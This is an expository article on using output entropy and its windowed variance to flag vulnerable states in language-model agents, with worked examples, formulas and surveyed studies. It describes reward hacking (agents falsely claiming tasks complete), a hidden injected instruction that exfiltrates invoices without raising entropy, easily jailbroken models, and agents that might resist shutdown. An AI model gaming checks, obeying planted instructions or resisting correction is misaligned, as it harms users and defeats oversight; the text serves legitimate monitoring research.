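# Output entropy and its windowed variance as measures of vulnerability in a language-model agent

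## The proposal and the background it needs

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and *output entropy* measures how widely those probabilities are spread. Entropy is low when one continuation has nearly all the probability and high when many continuations share it. Researchers have long used entropy to judge how much to trust a model's answers. A more ambitious proposal uses it to regulate an *agent*, a language model connected to software tools that let it change files or send messages. The proposal treats high output entropy, or large swings in it over a recent stretch of work, as a sign that the agent has entered a vulnerable state, in which a small disturbance could push it into failure or harm. While entropy remains high or unstable, safety is given more weight relative to the task.

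### One run, step by step

Suppose a user gives an agent a shared folder and tells it to "tidy this up and get rid of the old drafts". The agent lists the folder, opens some files and sorts the invoices by year. A monitor records the average output entropy of each step. For five routine steps, it might record the invented values 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms.

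Then the agent reaches a file called "report_final_OLD", which a colleague edited this morning. "Old" could refer to the name or to the date, and "get rid of" could mean delete or archive. The model's probability is now split between deleting the file, moving it and asking the user, and the entropy of the step is 1.4.

Output entropy has jumped, and so has its *windowed variance*, the variance over the last *w* tokens or steps. With a window of five steps, the variance rises from about 0.002 to about 0.21. Either change could trigger an increase in the *safety weight*, which sets how much safety counts against the task when the agent chooses an action. At the ordinary weight, the agent may choose deletion because it finishes the job and the estimated chance of destroying something valuable is small. At the raised weight, that chance counts for more, so the agent moves the file to a recoverable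 folder or asks. When entropy returns to its usual range, the weight falls and the agent resumes its normal pace.

The proposal is appealing mostly because it is efficient. An agent that checks every step with its user is safe but nearly useless, while a rule that slows the agent only at doubtful steps causes little delay. The signal also takes little extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the same folder might hold a file that the agent deletes at an entropy of 0.1 because its name resembles those of thousands of junk files in the training data. If that file mattered, the monitor would have missed the mistake because the entropy was low.

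### From logits to the next-token distribution

The pieces in which a model reads and writes text are *tokens*: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually many thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its *logit*, and a higher logit means a likelier token. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

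$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the *sampling temperature*, which the operator sets. The resulting probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. The software draws one token from it at random, adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "move", "delete" and "ask", logits of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5 give probabilities of 53, 35 and 12 per cent at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, sampled from their models at a temperature of 0.7, which would change the probabilities to 59, 34 and 7 per cent. They also used a common filter called top-p, set at 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities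 add up to at least 90 per cent. In the toy case, "move" and "delete" together reach 93 per cent, so the filter removes "ask".

In this example, the entropy falls with each adjustment even though the model and its logits stay the same. An entropy reading is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the monitor took it before or after temperature and filtering. An operator who sets the filter to get tidier text may also have removed the agent's option of asking.

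### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces tokens. An agent also needs a program that assembles a *context*, which holds the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier actions, and passes it to the model. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a command to move a file, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A context has limited room, so many agents also have a *memory*, a store of notes outside the model. The program copies relevant notes from the memory back into the context.

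The model retains nothing between calls. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) lists this statelessness among the obstacles to a stable agent, along with the tendency of a growing context to dilute what came earlier in it. The model also receives information about the world only as tokens, which limits what output entropy can reveal. An agent's state includes its fixed parameters, its context, its stored memory and the condition of its tools. If the backup service for the shared folder fails and no error message enters the context, every deletion becomes more dangerous, but the next-token distribution does not change.

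Entropy also changes during ordinary work. *ToolSafe* (2026) traced entropy token by token in agents built on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, as they alternated between written reasoning and tool calls. Without a safety guardrail, entropy declined steadily, so a controller that compared each reading with a constant baseline would misjudge the late part of the run. When a separate guard model detected an unsafe tool call and inserted a warning into the context, entropy rose. The controller would also respond to that warning as a sign of trouble, which is reasonable in this case.

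### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case for the proposal has four premises.

1. **Entropy tracks instability.** When output entropy or its windowed variance is high, the agent's behaviour is less settled.
2. **Instability tracks vulnerability.** When behaviour is less settled, a disturbance can more easily push the agent into failure or harm.
3. **A higher safety weight then reduces harm.** Shifting the balance towards safety at those moments prevents more damage than it causes.
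4. **The relations hold in deployment.** What was true on the tasks used for tuning stays true on the tasks the agent meets in use.

If all four hold, an agent that raises its safety weight in response to the signal will do less harm than one that does not. But each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and moderate correlations between successive steps give a weak correlation overall. Suppose entropy correlates with instability at 0.5, instability correlates with vulnerability at 0.5, and entropy is related to vulnerability only through instability. In the simplest linear case, entropy and vulnerability then correlate at 0.25.

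High entropy means a spread-out distribution, which makes repeated runs diverge, but runs can differ in wording and still agree in action, as when one says "move" and another "relocate". Models can also fail while highly confident. De Negri and colleagues studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of room. Models generate these loops with high confidence, so the researchers had to set their windowed-entropy alarm to fire on low values instead of high ones. Even so, across three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, neither this alarm nor any of five other untrained rules warned of a loop much more often than alarms fired at random. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did warn before most loops in two of the three models, so those activations contained some sign of the coming failure that entropy missed.

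Instability and vulnerability also don't always occur together. An agent that wavers between two harmless folder names is unstable but safe, while one that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a document may do so without wavering. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) describes a safety method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The method interprets entropy in the opposite direction, treating a local *drop* as the point at which the model commits to a decision and using it to time a safety reminder. Both interpretations could be right for different failures. If so, a controller has to identify the kind of failure before it can interpret the entropy signal.

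The safety weight multiplies an estimate of harm, so if the agent's estimate for deleting a file is zero, no weight will make deletion look worse. The timing of an alarm also matters. De Negri and colleagues separate *early warning*, an alarm before the failure starts, from *detection*, an alarm once it is under way, and show that the usual accuracy scores hardly distinguish the two. For an agent, the alarm has to come before the tool call, because a spike in entropy while the agent writes its report on the deleted files is too late to save them.

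The proposal would need the premise about deployment even if its other premises were secure. A threshold tuned on form-filling, where most tokens are predictable, would probably be exceeded constantly by an agent that drafts advertising copy.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal combines uncertainty estimation, the study of warning signs in dynamical systems, and attempts to give machines regulated internal states. No single publication appears to contain all of it.

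The proposal takes its signal, and the practice of acting on it, from uncertainty estimation. A classifier with a *reject option* declines to answer when its uncertainty passes a threshold, and researchers have applied the same idea to agents. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes monitors that track three statistics of agents' probabilities, including entropy and *varentropy*. Unlike windowed variance, varentropy measures how much surprise varies within a single distribution. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes a gate that hands a case to a human if the agent's situation is rare in past records, the distribution over its next step has high entropy, or a lot of money is at stake. That entropy is calculated over whole workflow steps, not tokens. Including money is sensible because entropy doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be.

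*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) applies a sliding window to entropy in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The method averages entropy over the robot's seven degrees of freedom at each step, then over each window, and scores the run by the window with the highest average. A score above a threshold can trigger a stop or a request for human help. The method uses a window because a brief spike can determine whether the robot drops an object, and an average over the whole run would hide it. Because the score uses the mean of each window rather than the variance, steady high entropy and a sudden burst can receive similar scores.

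Using variance as a warning sign has a precedent in dynamical systems, where fluctuations grow before some kinds of gradual transition. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) credits that account to the ecologist Marten Scheffer, but adds that in the class of models it analyses, collapse is an abrupt jump and entropy-based early warnings do not apply.

The idea that a machine might have a condition of its own to protect comes from neuroscience. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed machines built around *homeostasis*, the regulation by which living things keep their internal states within survivable limits. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, then tested a small version. Their network classified images of handwritten digits. Digits 5 to 9 could raise the network's learning rate, and digits 0 to 4 could lower it. At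 regular intervals, the network simulated how the current digit's change would affect its accuracy, then applied or rejected the change accordingly. The experimenters also swapped the labels of pairs of digits during training. With no swaps, the self-regulating network did slightly worse than one with a constant learning rate. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, it continued to learn, while the constant-rate network's accuracy fell nearly to chance. The result supports self-regulation under change, but the study used only two simple image datasets and did not compare the network with standard adaptive optimizers. A bad learning rate also directly impaired the network, whereas output entropy is only a measurement, and a high value does no damage itself.

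Later work extended the idea to language models. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, called for models that monitor and regulate internal states, partly for safety. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a working controller of this type for language-model agents. Its "arousal" variable builds up under sustained hostile input and otherwise decays. When arousal is high, the controller adds a restraining instruction to the model's prompt and limits its sampling temperature. It does not use entropy. *Moralogy Engine* (2025), in an argument about alignment, uses "vulnerability" to mean that an agent's goals can be frustrated, which is true of every agent at all times rather than a passing state. The abstract promises a measurement framework but does not mention entropy or variance.

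Two works come closest to the combined proposal. In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) built a small language model with randomness inside its hidden layers and added a controller. The controller uses entropy and related signals to choose whether to predict directly, compute further, seek retrieval-style support or abstain. It improved the balance between quality and the amount of computation, but the task was next-token prediction for short stories, where mistakes were not dangerous.

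The review *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) supplies the weighting that Ruffenach's controller lacks. It describes agents with a preferred range for each internal variable, which may include uncertainty, prediction error and stability. Leaving a range reduces the agent's reward, and the weights on stability, anticipation and exploration shift as conditions worsen. The possible failures Candia-Rivera identifies include excessive avoidance and instability caused by noisy uncertainty estimates. The framework concerns agents in general and does not mention token entropy, and its predictions have yet to be tested in experiments. It also mainly protects the agent's own viability, so an agent could delete a colleague's report from the shared folder while keeping every internal variable in range.

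## What makes an agent's state vulnerable

In the proposal, a state is vulnerable if a small disturbance could turn it into failure or harm. This definition leaves open what counts as failure, who suffers the harm and where the disturbance comes from. Vulnerability can therefore mean at least four things: a threat to the agent's own capacity to keep functioning, susceptibility to manipulation, proneness to error even without interference, or *exposure*, the amount of harm an error could now do.

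Vulnerability in one of these senses can increase without increasing in the others. If a user gives the folder-tidying agent permission to delete files permanently, its exposure rises, but it is no more likely to make a mistake and no easier to deceive. Anyone testing the premise that instability tracks vulnerability therefore has to specify which sense they mean.

### Threats to the agent's own functioning

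This sense of vulnerability comes from biology. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio argued that an intelligent agent needs the goal of preserving itself, as living things do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that an ordinary robot doesn't need this goal because people keep it powered, connected and at a comfortable temperature. Man and Damasio proposed making robots easier to damage. A robot with soft skin and embedded sensors could detect a cut that threatened the parts beneath and start a repair. They expected a machine that could be harmed to find its own ways to stay intact.

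Vulnerability of this kind doesn't require a body. In the digit-classifying network that Man and colleagues built, a wrong classification could lead to a bad learning rate and then to more wrong classifications. The researchers contrasted this network with earlier "homeostatic" systems, which kept an arbitrary number within a set range even though their operation didn't depend on that number. An agent that merely kept its output entropy within a range would resemble those earlier systems.

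*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) defines an agent as vulnerable when its internal state affects its ability to regulate that same state, so "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". In one of the paper's simulations, an agent that runs low on energy can no longer move, so it cannot reach the food that would restore its energy.

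*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines vulnerability in terms of the agent's future. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes in its sensors, its means of acting or its way of choosing actions make it more likely to reach a *terminal state*, from which it can do nothing further. Short of a terminal state, vulnerability depends on how easily a plausible disturbance would shrink the set of futures the agent can still reach.

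This definition has an awkward consequence for the proposal. As an agent's options shrink, its behaviour should become less varied, and the entropy of its choices should fall. Simulations agree. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, designed agents whose only goal is to keep their future behaviour as varied as possible. In the simplest version, the value of a starting state $s_0$ is

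$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t H(A \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $H(A \mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. An agent without energy can only stay where it is, so its action entropy is zero for ever. The best policy is a softmax over the discounted values of the states to which each action leads. With plenty of energy, most moves lead to states of similar value, so their probabilities are similar too. Close to starvation, only moves towards food avoid the dead end, and they take almost all the probability.

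*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) measured this effect on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. A full agent had 30 units of energy and used one per step. Above about 15 units, its action entropy was high and it travelled between the corners. Below that level, entropy dropped and it headed for food. This agent's goal was entropy itself, but the same pattern appeared in an agent based on *active inference*, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and informative observations. Although the agents were choosing among five moves in a toy world rather than generating tokens, a controller that treated high entropy as a sign of danger would have been most cautious when they were well fed.

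Kadambi and colleagues, who also want models to regulate internal states, divide embodiment into an external part, interacting with the world, and an internal part, continuously monitoring one's own condition. They argue that AI research has concentrated on the external part. In people, signals such as hunger and temperature shape memory, emotion and social behaviour, and they expect comparable signals to make models safer and more cooperative. One test they propose is a simulated task in which energy and temperature fluctuate, and the model must rest or find food even when that conflicts with its assignment. They offer less direct evidence that current models lack something. Some models failed to recognise a human figure in a pattern of dots, and even the better models of late 2025 failed when the pattern was rotated by 20 degrees. These failures are perceptual and don't show that internal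 states would help.

The journal *Neuron* published a version of the argument in April 2026. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* that the researchers want internal states to help a system defer its answer or seek more information when a situation is ambiguous. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'* lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence as signals such a system could track.

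This comes close to the entropy proposal, but it leaves open what makes an agent vulnerable if it only reads and writes text. Such an agent has no obvious counterpart to energy or temperature, and it is unclear what range its uncertainty should stay in or what it would lose outside that range. Better candidates might be the room left in its context or the condition of its memory and tools. An agent whose context overflows can lose its original instructions, including any instruction to save them, which fits Yoshida and Man's definition closely. But a program can count the remaining tokens directly, so there is no need to infer the number from entropy.

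Protecting the agent is also different from protecting its user. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. Man and Damasio proposed empathy as an answer to such worries, and Yoshida and Man tested a version of it. In their simulation, one agent had access to food and the partner beside it did not. Observing its partner's energy did not lead the agent to share. It shared reliably only when the designers added half of the partner's deficit to its own. If that result carries over to language-model agents, an agent that protects its own functioning will protect its user only if the designer separately builds in the user's interests.

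### Susceptibility to manipulation

An agent is vulnerable if an attacker's text can easily change what it does. This depends on how the next-token distribution would respond to different input, whereas entropy describes the distribution for the current input. The two are partly connected through softmax. Suppose the agent is choosing between moving a file and deleting it, each with a probability of 50 per cent. Text that raises the logit for deletion by 1 raises the probability of deletion to 73 per cent. If that probability had started at 2 per cent, the same change in the logit would raise it only to 5 per cent. High entropy can therefore indicate that a small change in the logits would be enough to change the agent's choice.

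A stronger hidden instruction could overturn the confident choice too. If it raised the logit for deletion by 10, deletion would end up with a probability of more than 99 per cent. Entropy would be low both before and after the attack.

Abreu Filho (2026), in *The Invariant Energetic Cost of Constraint Persistence*, combines entropy with a second measurement, *computational friction*, the extra internal work that a model does to hold back a harmful answer. Possible gauges include the time taken per token and the size of the model's internal activations. To isolate the work due to safety, an experimenter would compare the model $M$ with a copy, $M_{\neg\text{safety}}$, after removing from the copy's activations a direction associated with refusal:

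$$\Delta\Phi(x) = f(M, x) - f(M_{\neg\text{safety}}, x)$$

Here $f$ is the chosen gauge of friction and $x$ is the prompt. Friction and entropy together give four diagnoses of a model that faces a harmful request:

| | Low friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Reflexive: brittle and template-driven | Robust: deliberative and decisive |
| High entropy | Unconstrained: unsafe or easily jailbroken | Conflicted / vulnerable: struggling and inconsistent |

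In this matrix, the label "vulnerable" applies only when entropy and friction are both high. Yet an attacker could also manipulate a model that is "easily jailbroken", meaning that certain prompts bypass its safety training, or a brittle one that refuses only familiar wordings. When the request is harmful, high entropy is always a bad sign in the matrix, but low entropy may belong to either the most robust model or a brittle one. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports lower entropy in refusals than in harmful answers, but that comparison does not separate robust refusals from brittle ones.

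The matrix is a proposal without experiments, so its four diagnoses are hypotheses. Friction may also be hard to measure because, as Abreu Filho notes, standard models typically perform the same number of operations for each token, and the time per token depends on the hardware.

### Proneness to error

Entropy is most naturally connected with error. If an agent gives 60 per cent probability to the right action and 40 per cent to a wrong one, sampling will pick the wrong one 40 per cent of the time. The connection weakens when several options are acceptable, or when the model puts nearly all its probability on a mistake.

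In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) measured how strongly entropy is linked to bad behaviour in a working agent. They placed agents based on Qwen models in a text-based household game and added tempting shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. A simple classifier used the entropy of the agent's reasoning at one step to predict whether the next action would be bad, meaning invalid, backward or otherwise undesirable. Its AUROC, the chance that it would rank a random bad case above a random good one, was 0.601, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps caught 26 per cent of the bad actions, compared with 20 per cent for random flagging. With a score based on internal activations and facts about the situation, such as the previous action, the AUROC rose to 0.667.

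The activation score measured a tendency towards *reward hacking*, which means pursuing a high score at the expense of the intended task. The agent with the highest activation score did not take the most shortcuts. An agent fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless and reward-hacking examples had an exploit rate of 45 per cent, much higher than an agent trained on reward hacking alone. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a risky internal state may have no effect until the environment offers a risky action. The comparison can't establish this, because both agents had the same shortcuts available. But the general point is hard to dispute, since an agent can't choose an easy grader unless one is available.

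### Exposure

What an error could do depends on what is within the agent's reach. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, track this without looking inside the model at all. In their opening example, an agent looks up customer records, saves them to a working file and emails a summary to the team. Each step seems reasonable, but the email includes raw customer data. Their description of the agent's state has three parts:

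- *Data exposure* is the most sensitive data that the agent has accessed, on a scale of none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials (such as passwords).
- *Tool escalation* is the most powerful ability that the agent has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- *Reversibility* is whether anyone could undo the agent's actions fully, partly or not at all.

Data exposure and tool escalation never fall during a run, because an agent cannot undo having read a password. Twelve rules, none of which uses output entropy, sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Access to credentials is enough to make a state elevated. If the agent has also run code, the state is critical, and if it has made an irreversible network request, the state is violated.

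Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in simulated environments to estimate a matrix $\mathbf{P}$ of the probabilities of moving from one level to another in a single step. The chance of a violation within $h$ steps, starting from level $i$, is $[\mathbf{P}^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$. They fitted a separate matrix for each category of task. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5 per cent from any level.

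In 72 further runs, a monitor based on these probabilities detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, with false alarms on 11.8 per cent of safe runs. A language model that assessed each step separately detected 52.6 per cent, with false alarms on 38.2 per cent of safe runs.

Most of the monitor's accuracy may come from the task category, which it receives in advance. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in every communication run and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97 per cent of violations, with false alarms on 12 per cent of safe runs. The labels are also coarse because they depend on which tools the agent used, so an email can count as a leak even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first. The rules mainly cover leaks, so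 if the folder-tidying agent permanently deleted a colleague's internal report, its state would be rated no worse than mild.

Even a rough measure of exposure may be better than using uncertainty as a substitute. In a simulation in Wang's *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a robot crossed an arena with 12 obstacles. Its planner scored each candidate route by the remaining distance to the goal plus a weight, $\lambda$, times an estimate of risk. When risk was measured by how much several learned models disagreed about what would happen next, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 increased the collision rate from 26 to 34 per cent. When risk was based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, the same change cut the rate to 1 per cent. The uncertainty penalty had steered the robot towards predictable places, which in narrow corridors were closer to the hazards.

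Disagreement among the models had an AUROC of 0.60 for collisions, about the same as entropy in Wilhelm and Kao's game, so a signal that beats guessing can still worsen results when a planner acts on it. Wang extends this conclusion to token entropy by analogy, without an experiment on language models, and limits it to settings where the agent cannot observe everything relevant. Most language-model agents work in such settings.

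### Four cases that test entropy

Suppose the folder-tidying agent opens a document with a hidden instruction to email all invoices to an outside address. The instruction is clear, and the agent follows it as part of the job. This **manipulated but confident agent** may have low entropy at every step, because the next action is never in doubt. Entropy might rise briefly if the hidden instruction conflicts with the user's, but a well-written attack avoids that conflict. Under the proposal, the safety weight would then stay at its ordinary level while the agent emailed the invoices.

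Now suppose the user asks for a poem. Many words could begin each line, while some words later in the line are almost certain, so both output entropy and its windowed variance may be high. In this **uncertain poet** case, the agent is in no danger and is unlikely to make an error, since most of the options are acceptable. If the controller responds to the high values by asking the user for confirmation, it will interrupt the poem unnecessarily.

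Suppose an agent sorting invoices opens a settings file that contains the password to the company's backup server, then goes back to sorting. Its entropy is as low as before, as it should be, because the next step is obvious. But a small mistake, such as copying the settings file into a shared folder, could now cause serious harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules would rate this state as elevated, even though an entropy monitor would register no change.

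In the original example, the **agent faces an ambiguous request** and is unsure whether the "old drafts" include the file that a colleague edited this morning. The proposal works as intended in this case only if the model gives weight to more than one reading. A model that strongly tends to read "get rid of" as "delete" would be confident about a request that any careful person would ask about.

Entropy is therefore most likely to measure proneness to error, and then only for errors that arise because the model is undecided. It could partly measure susceptibility to manipulation, by identifying choices that a weak influence would change, but it cannot show how the agent would respond to a strong one. It would measure the agent's own functioning indirectly at best, and in the grid simulations the relation was the opposite. It cannot measure exposure even in principle, because the danger can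 rise while the context and the next-token distribution stay the same, as with the failed backup service. Expected harm is roughly the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. Entropy could help estimate only the probability, so the controller would have to estimate the damage from another source, such as a record of the agent's data access, tools and irreversible actions.

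## Output entropy and what it leaves out

If output entropy helps estimate expected harm, it does so by indicating how likely an error is. How well it does this depends on what the measure includes and how a monitor obtains it.

### The formula and its range

For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, output entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

The quantity $-\ln p_i$ is the *surprisal* of token $i$. It is 0 for a token that is certain to come next, 0.69 for one with a probability of 50 per cent and 4.61 for one with a probability of 1 per cent. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token's surprisal weighted by its probability.

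Surprisal is never negative, so entropy can't be either, and it is 0 only when a single token has all the probability. The maximum follows from Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{1}{p_i} \;\le\; \ln\left(\sum_i p_i \cdot \frac{1}{p_i}\right) = \ln n$$

Output entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, reaching about 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) divides average token entropy by this maximum, which makes models with different vocabularies easier to compare. On this scale from 0 to 1, however, an even choice between keeping a file and deleting it would score only 0.06.

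### Three distributions

Suppose the folder-tidying agent is about to tell the user that it will leave a file where it is. It could begin with "Keeping", "Leaving", "Retaining" or "Preserving", each with 25 per cent probability. The entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats, although all four wordings describe the same safe action.

At a routine step, the next token selects an action. "Move" has a probability of 97 per cent, and "copy", "rename" and "ask" have 1 per cent each:

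$$H = -0.97\ln 0.97 - 3(0.01\ln 0.01) = 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168$$

Later the agent comes to a folder that has no backup. "Delete" has a probability of 99 per cent and "ask" has 1 per cent:

$$H = -0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 = 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056$$

The harmless choice of wording has about 25 times the entropy of the destructive command. A controller that raised the safety weight in proportion to entropy would therefore set it higher for phrasing a sentence than for deleting the folder.

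The entropy formula doesn't account for the tokens' effects, so the entropy is 0.056 whether "delete" has a probability of 99 per cent and "ask" 1 per cent, or the other way round.

### Surprisal, perplexity, varentropy and semantic entropy

Several other measures use the same probabilities or the text that they produce, and researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable with entropy.

To measure surprisal, a monitor takes the probability of the token that the model actually generated and calculates $-\ln p$. It ignores how the remaining probability was distributed. *Perplexity* extends this to an answer of $N$ tokens by averaging their surprisals and exponentiating the result:

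$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln p(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $t_{<j}$ is everything before it. A perplexity of 4 means that each token in the answer was, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Varentropy is the variance of surprisal within one distribution:

$$V = \sum_i p_i\,(-\ln p_i - H)^2$$

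The variance of surprisal is 0 when all the possible tokens are equally likely, because they all have the same surprisal. It is higher when one token is likely and some others are very unlikely.

Semantic entropy requires several complete answers to the same prompt. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, describe the standard procedure. A monitor samples $N$ answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares:

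$$SE = -\sum_{k}\frac{|C_k|}{N}\ln\frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

where $|C_k|$ is the number of answers in group $k$. If seven of ten sampled answers propose moving a file and three propose deleting it, semantic entropy is 0.611, however many different words the answers use.

For the three distributions above, the measures give these values:

| | Four wordings | Routine step | Destructive command |
|---|---|---|---|
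| Output entropy | 1.386 | 0.168 | 0.056 |
| Surprisal of the likeliest token | 1.386 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Perplexity of that token | 4.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Varentropy | 0 | 0.609 | 0.209 |
| Semantic entropy, with unlimited samples | 0 | 0.168 | 0.056 |

Semantic entropy corrects the false alarm about wording, but it still ranks the destructive command below the routine step. With only ten samples, there is a 90 per cent chance that all of them would be deletions, and the estimated semantic entropy would then be 0. Varentropy also gives the wordings the lowest score, but it does so because they are equally likely, so it would also be 0 for an even choice between keeping and deleting a file.

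Publications name these measures differently, so a reported "entropy" may be something else. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies "perplexity" to single tokens. In *SWARM-LLM*, Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath (2026) describe a system that answers easy questions with small local models and sends hard ones to a large cloud model. Their "normalised sequence entropy" averages $-p\ln p$ over the generated tokens and ignores the alternatives to each one. Each token's term peaks at a probability of about 37 per cent and then falls as the token becomes less likely. A token with a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.347 and one with a probability of 1 per cent scores 0.046, so a very surprising token would look like a sign of confidence.

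### Ignorance, ambiguity and several right answers

A model's probabilities can be spread out for reasons that call for different responses. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and further information can reduce it. For example, the agent can check the access log to find out whether anyone still uses a file. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task. If "old drafts" could refer to the files' names or their dates, the log can't show which the user meant, so the agent should ask.

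In a survey of the field, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the usual mathematical separation. It considers many possible models, with different parameters $\theta$, that are all plausible given the same training data. For an input $x$ and an output $y$,

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

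For an ensemble of models, total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part, called mutual information, measures how much the models' predictions differ.

Suppose there are only two such models, and each gives "move" and "delete" a probability of 50 per cent. Their average is also 50–50, so the total entropy is 0.693. All of it is aleatoric, because the two models give the same probabilities. Now suppose one model gives "move" a probability of 100 per cent and the other gives "delete" 100 per cent. The average and the total entropy are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

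An agent normally runs on a single model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure. The epistemic term is then zero by construction, and the formula classifies all entropy as aleatoric even if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A single distribution therefore can't show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Lin and colleagues list some substitutes, such as training several slightly different versions of a model or prompting one model repeatedly. They also cite work in which *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. The activations in those experiments contained information that the output probabilities lacked.

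High entropy sometimes needs no response. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that many steps in an agent's work have several valid actions. An agent can find a customer's order by name or by order number, and an even split between the two would be harmless. Pawar and colleagues give a similar example from question answering. A model asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial may correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Even semantic entropy would be high here, because the answers differ in meaning.

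Tools blur the distinction further. An unreliable search service adds noise that the model can't remove by knowing more, but the agent may be able to reduce it by repeating the search. To be useful to a controller, a measure should show which action would reduce the uncertainty, and the entropy value doesn't.

### How measurement changes the number

In the earlier toy example of "move", "delete" and "ask", entropy is 0.96 at a temperature of 1, 0.86 at 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.1. A threshold set at one temperature is therefore meaningless at another. At 0.7, removing "ask" with the top-p filter lowers the entropy from 0.86 to 0.65.

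Many monitors also receive only part of the distribution. Commercial services that return probabilities usually return only those of the $k$ most likely tokens, which the monitor rescales to add up to 1. This lowers the maximum entropy from $\ln n$ to $\ln k$. For the four equally likely wordings, a monitor that received two candidates would calculate 0.693 instead of 1.386, and one that received a single candidate would always calculate 0. When Pawar and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to three on a set of finance and law questions, the AUROC of their token-based score rose from 0.621 to 0.721. They suggest that the additional candidates were informative when an answer depended on a precise date, name or amount.

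Averaging entropy over an answer can hide uncertainty in the part that matters. Suppose 199 tokens of a 200-token answer have an entropy of 0.05 and the remaining token, which determines whether the agent deletes a file, has an entropy of 1.4. That token raises the average only from 0.050 to 0.057. In one of the finance answers that Pawar and colleagues examined, the model got only the year of a date wrong, so the error occupied a small part of the text.

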